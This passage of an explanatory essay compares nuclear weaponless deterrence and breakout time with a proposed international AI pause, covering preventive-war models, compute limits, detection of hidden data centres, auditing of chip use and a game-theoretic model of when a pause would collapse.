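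On the first point, Ford reasonably replies that the captured city is a problem for existing arsenals too, since a threat of nuclear retaliation for a small land grab is hard to believe. On the second, the physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think that countries unable to rearm could still rely on allies that can. But such an ally would need months to rebuild its weapons, so the country under attack would depend on conventional forces until then. Weaponless deterrence therefore seems better suited to discouraging a rush to build nuclear weapons than to replacing everything those weapons do now.

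The threat to rearm may also fail to deter some countries from racing to build a bomb. A country that fears its neighbour's much larger army might prefer that both have the bomb rather than neither. In that case, its neighbour's threat to rearm would deter it very little. Ford notes that writers on weaponless deterrence had paid little attention to this.

Schelling, an economist who had helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, worried most about war. He pointed out that no country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the Second World War ended. If disarmed powers went to war again, or expected to, each would have to assume that the others were rearming. The first to finish could bomb its enemy's weapons plants, attack its leaders, or threaten it with nuclear attack unless it let in inspectors to find and dismantle its programme. It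 could call any of these self-defence. In this "nervous world", as Schelling called it, governments would therefore keep rearmament plans and target lists ready at all times.

A difference in rebuilding speed would make this worse. In *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, Ford argues that a state that expects to rebuild more slowly has a reason to start earlier in a crisis. To finish at the same time as a rival that needs 90 days, a state that needs 120 would have to start a month earlier. If the rival noticed, it would probably start too. Critics compare this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on attacking before Russia could finish mobilising its larger and slower army.

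Mazarr replied that governments were highly unlikely to adopt plans for firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing because a government that is about to lose its advantage has a strong reason to use it, whatever its official plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that a race would become steadier once both sides had some weapons ready. Ford objects that this amounts to admitting that armed rivals are more stable than disarmed ones. Blair's argument also doesn't apply to the early weeks, when only one side has weapons.

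Schelling tentatively suggested another way out. The rivals could agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal under the inspections that had previously enforced disarmament, so that neither had a lead. Such an agreement would be very hard to negotiate during a crisis, but governments could write the procedure into the disarmament treaty and practise it.

Missile defences might also help. Schell thought a large, tested defence could stop the few untested missiles a cheating country would have, making its lead less useful. But if the cheating country also had good defences, it could block the first weapons its rivals rebuilt. Harald Müller, a German political scientist, proposed limiting each country's defences so that the others' combined missiles could overwhelm them. This would work only if the others were willing to act together.

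Schelling's "nervous world" seems most realistic for states that are days or weeks from a weapon. In 1914, governments had only days to change course. A year-long race would leave more time to negotiate, but also more time to bomb the other side's plants.

### Whether the ability to rebuild would survive an attack

Weaponless deterrence works only if a state can still build weapons after another state attacks it. Drell and Jeanloz think states could protect their facilities by burying them deep underground and spreading them out. Ford objects that an attacker would have to destroy only one essential part of the process, so a state would have to protect all of it, including the material, the assembly plant, the missiles and the transport links between them.

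For example, suppose rebuilding takes five steps, each at one site with a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. If the state has two independent sites for each step, the chance that at least one survives for every step is 95 percent. Duplicating sites therefore works well in principle, but a disarmed world would have to keep twice as many places for making bombs.

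The state would also have to keep its weapons-making skills. *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?* (Ford 2010) describes how the United States struggled to resume making the plutonium cores of its weapons, and an exotic material needed to refurbish the W-76 warhead, after it had stopped producing them, even though it still had thousands of warheads and a large budget. Ford suspects that dictatorships would find it easier than democracies to keep paying for a weapons industry that makes no weapons. If so, one of two rivals that began with the same rebuild time might become slower than the other, and might not realise until a crisis.

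### Models of preventive war

Formal models treat these dangers as a bargaining problem. A state might promise not to use a future bomb to demand concessions, but it can't prove that it will keep the promise. A rival may therefore prefer to fight now. Fighting makes sense only if the rival expects the bomb to do it more harm than a war to prevent it would.

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added the point that building a bomb is a choice. In their model, one state decides whether to invest in weapons, and its rival decides whether to attack. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war. The first state doesn't build if it knows the rival would rather attack than let it get the bomb, and otherwise the rival lets it build. War becomes possible when the investment might go unnoticed, because the first state is then tempted to finish in secret and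 the rival may attack on suspicion.

A simplified version shows why. Let p be the probability, in the rival's judgement, that the first state is secretly building a bomb. Let d be the harm the bomb would do to the rival and c the cost of an attack that reliably prevents it. The rival gains from attacking if:

p × d > c

If d is 50 and c is 10, the rival should attack once it thinks the probability that the state is building a weapon is above 20 percent. If its judgement is accurate, four out of five attacks at that threshold would hit a state that wasn't building anything. If a better air force reduced c to 2, the threshold would fall to 4 percent, and 24 out of 25 attacks at that threshold would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also find in their full model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming. They use this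 result to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The same approach shows roughly how good monitoring has to be. Suppose that a successful dash is worth 50 to the first state and being attacked is worth −100. If the rival always attacks when it detects a dash and never otherwise, a dash stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection is above one in three. If the rival responds to only half of the dashes it detects, the threshold rises to two in three. Inspections can therefore deter without being perfect, but they have to be much better if nobody expects a firm response.

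In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that works towards a bomb while its rival sees only imperfect signs of progress. The rival can tolerate the programme while success looks distant, because it can still attack later. It has more reason to attack as the bomb seems to get closer, but the first state may succeed if the rival underestimates its progress. The model fits a world of latent states fairly well, since a short breakout time leaves the rival less room to wait and makes intelligence errors more serious.

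Their earlier paper, *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), also covers the case where neither rival has a new weapon. War was more likely when one side was expected to gain more than the other, and when both feared that war would follow as soon as one of them had the weapon. Schelling's argument depends on a similar fear. If both sides expect the winner of a race to attack, the side that expects to lose has a reason to fight before the race begins.

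These models assume that governments weigh costs and benefits consistently, and the simplified version assumes that an attack always works. The strikes on Iran left its uranium stock unaccounted for, so neither assumption is reliable. An attack that only delays the bomb has a smaller benefit, and it may lead a government that had been holding back to start building.

### When inspection helps the attacker

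Debs and Monteiro's result seems to favour as much openness as possible. Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why governments often refuse it. Inspections that let a rival confirm a state is keeping an agreement can also reveal where the state's forces are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can prove compliance without revealing enough to make an attack attractive.

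Suppose one state won't sign an agreement unless inspectors have at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. That requires access to 60 percent of its rival's military sites, but the rival thinks it would be unsafe to reveal more than 40 percent. They can't reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one and neither is being unreasonable. Merely sending more inspectors wouldn't change this, but a sensor that detected violations without revealing the location of other forces could make an agreement possible.

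Coe and Vaynman tested the idea against the arms competition between the great powers after the First World War, the Cold War, and Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991. In Iraq, American intelligence reportedly used UN inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, including targets that belonged to those services. So Saddam had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had few weapons to hide, and his obstruction then looked like evidence of weapons. Iran made a similar complaint about inspections after its plants were bombed. Both governments had a record of concealment, so their stated fears can't explain all their behaviour.

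Under weaponless deterrence, states would need to let inspectors see their rebuilding facilities, so that nobody could start rearming unnoticed, and also keep those facilities safe from attack. This is a serious problem, because inspection would make it impossible to keep the facilities' locations secret. Schelling made the same point about proposals to store warheads under international supervision. Deep tunnels could ease the conflict, because a state can safely reveal the location of a site that an enemy can't destroy. Duplicating sites also helps.

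### More than two states

Most of these models have two states, but several dozen countries have had enrichment or reprocessing plants. Ten states have 45 bilateral relationships to manage instead of one, and each state has to worry about its rivals acting together as well as separately. Two states might agree on equal rebuild times, but a third that fears both would want to be able to rebuild faster than either.

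False alarms also become more likely as the number of states grows. If each state has a 2 percent chance each year of doing something innocent that others mistake for a dash to build a weapon, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 4 percent with two states, 18 percent with ten, and 47 percent with 31. The 2 percent rate is invented, and most false alarms would not lead to war, but the example shows why a system that works for two rivals could be dangerous with 30 states.

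One state's decision to rebuild could also set off many others, which the strategist Brad Roberts called "wildfire" proliferation. Another contributor to Mazarr's volume, Peter Wilson, wondered whether any American president who knew this might happen would restart weapons production except in response to the most extraordinary threat. David Kay, who had led inspections in Iraq, added that leaders sometimes avoid recognising violations so that they don't have to deal with the consequences, as the Allies did with German violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Both kinds of reluctance would make the 14-day decision in the rearmament example much longer. If it took 100 days, the lead would grow from 44 days to 130, and a 90-day dash would finish before anyone had decided what to do.

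Having more states that could build weapons might improve stability in one way, by making it harder for any of them to gain from arming first. A state with five new bombs might be able to disarm one rival, but it could hardly destroy the facilities that ten rivals would use to rebuild their weapons. It would know that several of them were likely to rearm, and that they could impose sanctions or fight with conventional weapons in the meantime. This is a strong argument against the fear that a short lead would let one country dominate the world. The argument is weaker for a country whose neighbours care little what happens to it, and every member of a coalition would be tempted to leave the others to act.

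### Whether politics has to change first

Charles Glaser, a political scientist, argued in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that disarmament is least useful when it is safest. If the major powers get on well enough to disarm safely, their existing weapons pose little danger. If they don't, disarming could make a conventional war more likely and start a race to rearm. Relations can also deteriorate after everyone has disarmed.

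One reply is that good relations don't prevent accidents, unauthorised launches or theft, so even friendly governments would face fewer of these risks if no weapons were assembled. Schell's supporters also deny that trust has to come first, since weaponless deterrence is meant to let distrustful states disarm. But the worked example suggests that these states would still need to cooperate closely on inspections, rebuild times and hidden material, and it's hard to see deeply hostile governments doing this for decades.

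In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), George Perkovich and James Acton tried to set out the conditions for abolition. They began with political conflicts, including those over Taiwan and Kashmir and in the Middle East, because states in serious disputes would be reluctant to give up their weapons. Governments would also need verification they trusted, tighter control of enrichment and reprocessing, and enforcement that no single powerful country could block. Perkovich and Acton expected states to keep some ability to rebuild as a hedge anyway, so they treated that ability as something to manage.

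Their conditions address several of the objections. Settling disputes reduces the chance of the war that Schelling feared, and reliable enforcement shortens the delay before a response. But the conditions are demanding, and some depend on each other. For example, a government may refuse to settle a dispute until it feels secure, which may not happen until the dispute is settled. Perkovich later stressed, in a 2025 text from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that high-level political dialogue is vital to disarmament.

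Müller worried that even a successful system of virtual arsenals would preserve the organisations that prepare for nuclear war, and that these organisations would have an interest in keeping disarmament incomplete. He would accept such a system only as a temporary stage. Non-nuclear states could also object if the former nuclear powers kept a right to rebuild that others lacked, which would reproduce the inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Giving every country the same right would be fairer, but it would increase the number of states to monitor.

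## How long an AI breakout would take, and whether it could be seen

When two disarmed states race to rearm, the result depends mostly on how long each needs and how soon the other notices. The same would be true if governments agreed to stop AI short of some dangerous level. AI breakout time is the time a capable actor would need to go from permitted to dangerous AI. It is harder to estimate than nuclear breakout time because a bomb needs a roughly known amount of uranium, while nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous AI system needs.

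### What latent AI capability consists of

A developer trains an AI model on specialised chips, which process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A company or government that obeyed a limit on training could still have the chips to train a stronger model, the weights of existing models, and the research knowledge to improve them.

The chips are the closest match to an enrichment plant. An operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a stronger model, much as centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Very few companies can produce them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it builds about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and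 China agree to slow AI down, thought that most chips fail after about five years of use. A hidden stock of chips would therefore not last as long as a hidden stock of plutonium, which keeps for thousands of years.

Weights resemble partly enriched uranium, since someone has already done most of the work. But anyone who has the weights can copy them almost effortlessly, so inspectors could never account for them as they do for nuclear material. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

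In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal took away only a small part of the new model's gain, presumably because much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). People who downloaded them can train the model further, and Moonshot cannot take the copies back. A breakout estimate would need to include how much work it would take to recover the missing skill, which the test scores don't show.

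Research knowledge is the least visible part. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group trying to surpass the best existing models would need far more chips to learn which ideas were worth using.

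### A pause defined by breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, a writer on an AI forum proposed a pause modelled on the 2015 Iran deal and its one-year breakout time. The proposal would cap AI at a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would still need two to three years to build dangerous AI. The writer counted AI as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. Most other proposals for a pause would freeze companies where they are, ban AI above a dangerous level, or cap the number of chips.

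The main reason for measuring time is that AI speeds up AI research. If each model helps its developer build the next, going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60 to 80 percent. A model could therefore be harmless itself and still leave other governments too little time to react.

The writer contrasted this with uranium, where each kilogram takes the same work as the last. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the last stretch of enrichment is also short. Still, a better model may well speed up its owner's research, while enriched uranium doesn't make the centrifuges run faster.

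The target of two to three years includes a large margin for error. The writer wanted at least one year in practice, because governments and international bodies are slow, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. The writer admitted that the one-year minimum is also somewhat arbitrary.

Meeting the target would require reducing the AI capability that already exists. The writer believed that, at current rates, AI was only one to two years from improving itself without human help, so the proposal included deleting the weights of some of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6. But deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight model, which the writer put six to eight months behind the leaders. On those figures, deletion would raise the breakout time to about one and a half to two and a half years. The rest of the increase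 would have to come from limiting chips, since a team with fewer chips makes slower progress.

The limits would also have to change. If someone leaked a more efficient training method or released a powerful open-weight model, the authority would lower the permitted level or the number of chips each owner could have. The Iran deal had no such mechanism and had less need for one, because the physics of enrichment doesn't change. Experts still disagreed widely about Iran's breakout time, even with an agreed formula and published inspection data. Without either, estimates of AI breakout time would differ much more, and a government that disliked an order to delete its best model would have plenty of grounds to dispute the authority's estimate.

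### Limits on computing power

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty with fixed limits instead. The draft, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.

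These limits are easier to check than a breakout time, because inspectors can count chips and calculate operations. But they do not guarantee that a breakout would take any particular amount of time. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how large a training run would be dangerous, and because they thought limits that were too high would be far worse than limits that were too low. They note that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so their limit would have banned it.

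Other drafts are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that four set a ceiling on training. The institute's was the lowest, at 10²⁴, and the two highest were 10²⁷, a thousand times as much.

Another option is to limit a measure of what models can do. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea, with reservations. Unlike a limit on operations, a limit on loss would not go out of date when algorithms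 improved. However, pretraining loss does not reflect later training, in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. Outsiders also can't observe loss, so a rival government would need access to the company's models or records.

### A worked example

The time needed for a training run is:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × efficiency gain)

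The efficiency gain is 1 for today's algorithms and 6 for algorithms that need a sixth of the operations to reach the same capability. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a large training run it averages about 4 × 10¹⁴, because it spends much of its time idle until data arrives.

Suppose someone has 10,000 H100-equivalents and wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. If algorithms become six times as efficient over the next year, the same chips can then train an equally capable model in about 48 days.

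| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Equal to 10²⁶ after a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 48 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 16 months |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | 13 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | 83 years |

The example is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a dangerous model. The times cover one successful run and leave out earlier experiments, failed attempts and data collection, just as nuclear breakout time leaves out weaponisation. But someone who starts from the weights of an existing model has less to do.

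The bottom row helps explain the 16-chip limit. An owner with 16 chips would need 18 days to pass 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires monitoring, and five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The limit protects well against large secret runs on small clusters, but only while algorithms stay the same. After a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the 16 chips would need ten months to match what a run of 10²⁴ operations achieves now.

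Better algorithms also weaken the ban itself. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would match a run of 10²⁶ today in about two years and seven months. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore lose its effect gradually, on a schedule nobody had agreed to, whereas the limits in the Iran deal expired on negotiated dates. For this reason, the institute's draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

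### Whether algorithms would improve that fast

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts models' scores on different tests onto a common scale. It is an outside estimate, because AI companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent progress, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing power Claude models needed. This supports the idea that algorithms are improving quickly. If outsiders' overestimates have grown over time, the true gain from algorithms may be more than sixfold a year.

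In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for most agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, since small unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the largest. Nesov guessed that one of the largest, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Training it on 10,000 chips would take about two years and five months, or 290 days with the roughly threefold efficiency gain that Nesov thinks became available during 2026. Such guesses are uncertain, and Kaplan's figures led Nesov to halve an earlier estimate of the computing power behind another Claude model.

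A hidden project might not get the full sixfold gain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In a made-up example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A cluster of 10,000 chips can do 10²⁵ operations in a month, so it would probably get most of the benefit. A cluster of 16 chips would get much less, which makes the ten-month figure for the institute's limit too pessimistic.

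An agreement that restricted research would also slow progress. Scher informally guesses that making advanced AI research illegal would reduce total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for research, so taking chips away from researchers should slow the discovery of better algorithms. If a sixfold gain took three years instead of one, then after a year of progress the run in the example would take about 160 days instead of 48.

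So the 48-day figure is plausible today, when thousands of researchers are improving algorithms with large numbers of chips. It is probably too short for a world that has restricted both the research and the chips. But AI systems already do part of this research, and they are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, so a government's ban could slow the work less than expected.

### What outsiders could see

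Koopmanschap and Barten asked how large a hidden data centre could be before someone found it. They assumed that each H100-equivalent and the equipment around it use about a kilowatt. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment that is visible from above.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If the owner is not hiding the site | If the owner is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
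| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy to find | Difficult to hide, but nobody could rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Nobody could rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or supermarket | Very hard to find |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | Very hard to find |

The 10,000-chip boundary is based on one piece of open research, in which an automated classifier of satellite images identified every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that the effect of deliberate hiding is very uncertain, so the last column of the table is mostly judgement.

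Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. An earlier study estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

Sales records can help with smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but it located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. China has about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is an upper limit on the size of any one hidden cluster, and isn't evidence that one exists. Inspectors with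 the manufacturers' records could presumably lower that limit a lot.

The detection estimates cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Based on the worked example, such sites could do a run of 10²⁶ operations in one to ten months. If other governments took 60 days to notice a run on 10,000 chips, they would have 230 days of warning with today's algorithms. With a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, the run would finish 12 days before they noticed it.

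A secret data centre would take time to build, as secret nuclear plants did, so outsiders might find it before any training began. They would have less time if the owner moved chips into an existing building.

### Watching the known data centres

Most of the world's AI chips are in known data centres, which their owners could also use for a breakout. From outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. A company with a million H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so occasional inspections would not be enough. Monitoring would have to be nearly continuous, as it was with the online enrichment monitors in Iran.

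Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think known sites are the easier problem, because inspectors know where the chips are and could have the power cut as a last resort. They also think governments could track newly made chips, since few factories produce them. Governments would still have to find the chips that already existed when an agreement began.

Researchers have suggested many ways to monitor known chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) compares physical inspections with on-chip devices that would report the chips' location remotely. Inspections could start immediately but need access to the buildings, which governments and companies may refuse. Other researchers would combine up to six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Much of the technology for less intrusive monitoring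 doesn't exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that getting it ready would take one to two years. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government coordinate construction of one fully verifiable data centre and that its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without other countries' help.

Even good monitoring would have measurement errors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log how they use every hour of chip time, so that auditors can check how much goes into making models more capable. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to deceive the auditors.

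Auditors would face the same problem as nuclear inspectors at large reprocessing plants, where a small percentage error can hide a large amount. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, a 6 percent error equals the output of 60,000 chips, which could do 10²⁶ operations in 48 days. Auditors could confirm that the company had cut its research by half and still miss a run of that size, so they would need other evidence, such as camera footage, network measurements or employees' accounts.

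Employees may be the best source on secret research, which needs so few chips that physical monitoring can't find it. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban or make cheating less likely, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and automated reviews of companies' code. The number of people who could push AI forward is probably in the tens of thousands, so a government could realistically keep track of many of them. There is some precedent for rewarding whistleblowers, as an American programme has paid people more than $2 billion since 2010 for reporting financial crimes. The precedent for inspections is less encouraging, because no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever used its right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

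### How much computing power could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 0.5 percent of the world's AI computing power would remain undeclared under the agreement in its scenario, with an 80 percent chance that the share is between 0.1 and 1.4 percent. Astral Codex Ten gives a more cautious figure of 1.5 percent. Both figures are judgements about a hypothetical agreement, and both assume that the United States enforces it competently.

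Half a percent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted is about 100,000, enough for 10²⁶ operations in a month. The same share could become more dangerous as the total number of chips grows. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by early 2029, and 0.5 percent of that is a million, enough for the same run in three days.

The figures used to estimate AI breakout time vary widely in quality.

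| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power used by 10,000 H100-equivalents | about 10 MW | Manufacturer's specifications |
| Training of most Claude models released in 2026 | under 10²⁶ operations | Anthropic's own records |
| Chips traced to an owner | 15.7 million of 20.2 million | Count from public sources, partly estimated |
| Smallest site that satellites find reliably | about 10,000 H100-equivalents | One test on satellite images |
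| Improvement in algorithms | about sixfold a year | Statistical estimate |
| Error in auditing a company's chip use | about 6 percent | Judgement |
| Undeclared computing power | about 0.5 percent | Judgement, helped by a model |
| Training run that would be too dangerous | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations | Judgement |
| Breakout time that governments should aim for | two to three years | Judgement |

The measured figures are mostly about hardware. The size of a dangerous training run affects breakout time the most and is the least certain. Across the thousandfold range in the table, the run could take 10,000 chips anywhere from three days to eight years.

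Disagreement about that endpoint also explains why the AI Futures Project is much less worried about hidden chips than the worked example would suggest. Its members ask how long a secret project would take to develop AI well beyond today's, not how long it would take to repeat a run of 10²⁶ operations. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reply, apparently from one of them, which estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of secretly producing AI better than top human experts before 2040. Astral Codex Ten similarly reports that hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. Estimates of how soon Iran could have a weapon also differed partly because they used different endpoints.

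The AI Futures Project published its scenario in July 2026, five months before Kaplan's figures came out. One commenter in backslashN's thread concluded that hidden projects would be easier than the scenario assumes, so a pause could not last as long. That is probably right, but it's hard to tell how much shorter the pause would have to be. Kaplan's figures show how little computing power it took to train models Anthropic was willing to release, while an agreement would aim to prevent more dangerous ones.

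## Whether a world of latent AI capability could be stable

If the United States and China paused AI development, each would have to watch for the other to resume first, much like two disarmed nuclear powers. But an AI pause could get harder to keep over time, because factories would still be making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, calculates how quickly that could happen. It is the most complete model so far of cheating on an AI pause.

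### A leader, a follower and a growing stock of chips

The main example has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower carries on, Gan puts the time the follower needs to catch up at 12 months, twice its original lag. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from what the leader has already done. It learns quickly while there is a lot to learn, but as the gap closes, it has to rely on its own slower research.

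In a simplified version, the follower's own research moves at a steady speed a, and it also picks up a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month. Then:

catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

The ratio δG/a compares the follower's borrowed progress with its own progress at the start. If the ratio is about 3.9, the follower borrows roughly four-fifths of its progress and takes 12 months to close a six-month lead. Both durations are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan did not measure the four-fifths share, but calculated what it would have to be for the two durations to be consistent.

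If both countries stop improving their AI, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Research speed doubles only once a year. A follower that starts cheating after a year can therefore do its own research twice as fast as it could have at the beginning, and would catch up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it would catch up in 5.7 months. A government that watched only the gap would not notice that the catch-up time had shrunk.

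### How much monitoring a pause would need

Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for strategic control. The two countries expect to share control equally unless only one advances. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation | Value to the country |
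|---|---|---|
| It advances while its rival stays paused | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It stays paused while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. With monitoring, a rival that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, and the cheater also ends up with 1.0. If q is the chance of discovery, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

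q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This gives a q of at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent.

Inspectors also have to discover the cheating before the cheater catches up. If they detect a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32 percent when mw is 0.383. At the start of the pause, w is 12 months, so m has to be about 0.032, or an average wait of 31 months for a discovery.

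Such slow inspectors would miss 68 percent of attempts to cheat, so they can deter cheating only because the penalty is large. To miss only 10 percent, they would need to be six times as effective, which in Gan's example would cost far more than cooperation is worth. The condition therefore applies to governments that calculate well and offers little protection against one that misjudges its chances.

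Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the monthly rate of discovery. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to reach a 32 percent chance of discovery. Once the follower can catch up faster than that, the monitoring a pause requires outweighs the benefit of cooperating.

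| Months since the pause began | Catch-up time | Discoveries needed per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0, the value of racing, after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that point, but both governments would rather race than pay for that deterrence.

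### What would make the pause last longer

The limit moves a great deal when Gan changes the inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
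| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. Gan assumes it would reduce the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent. 31.8 months is close to the end of the proposed three-year pause, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart.

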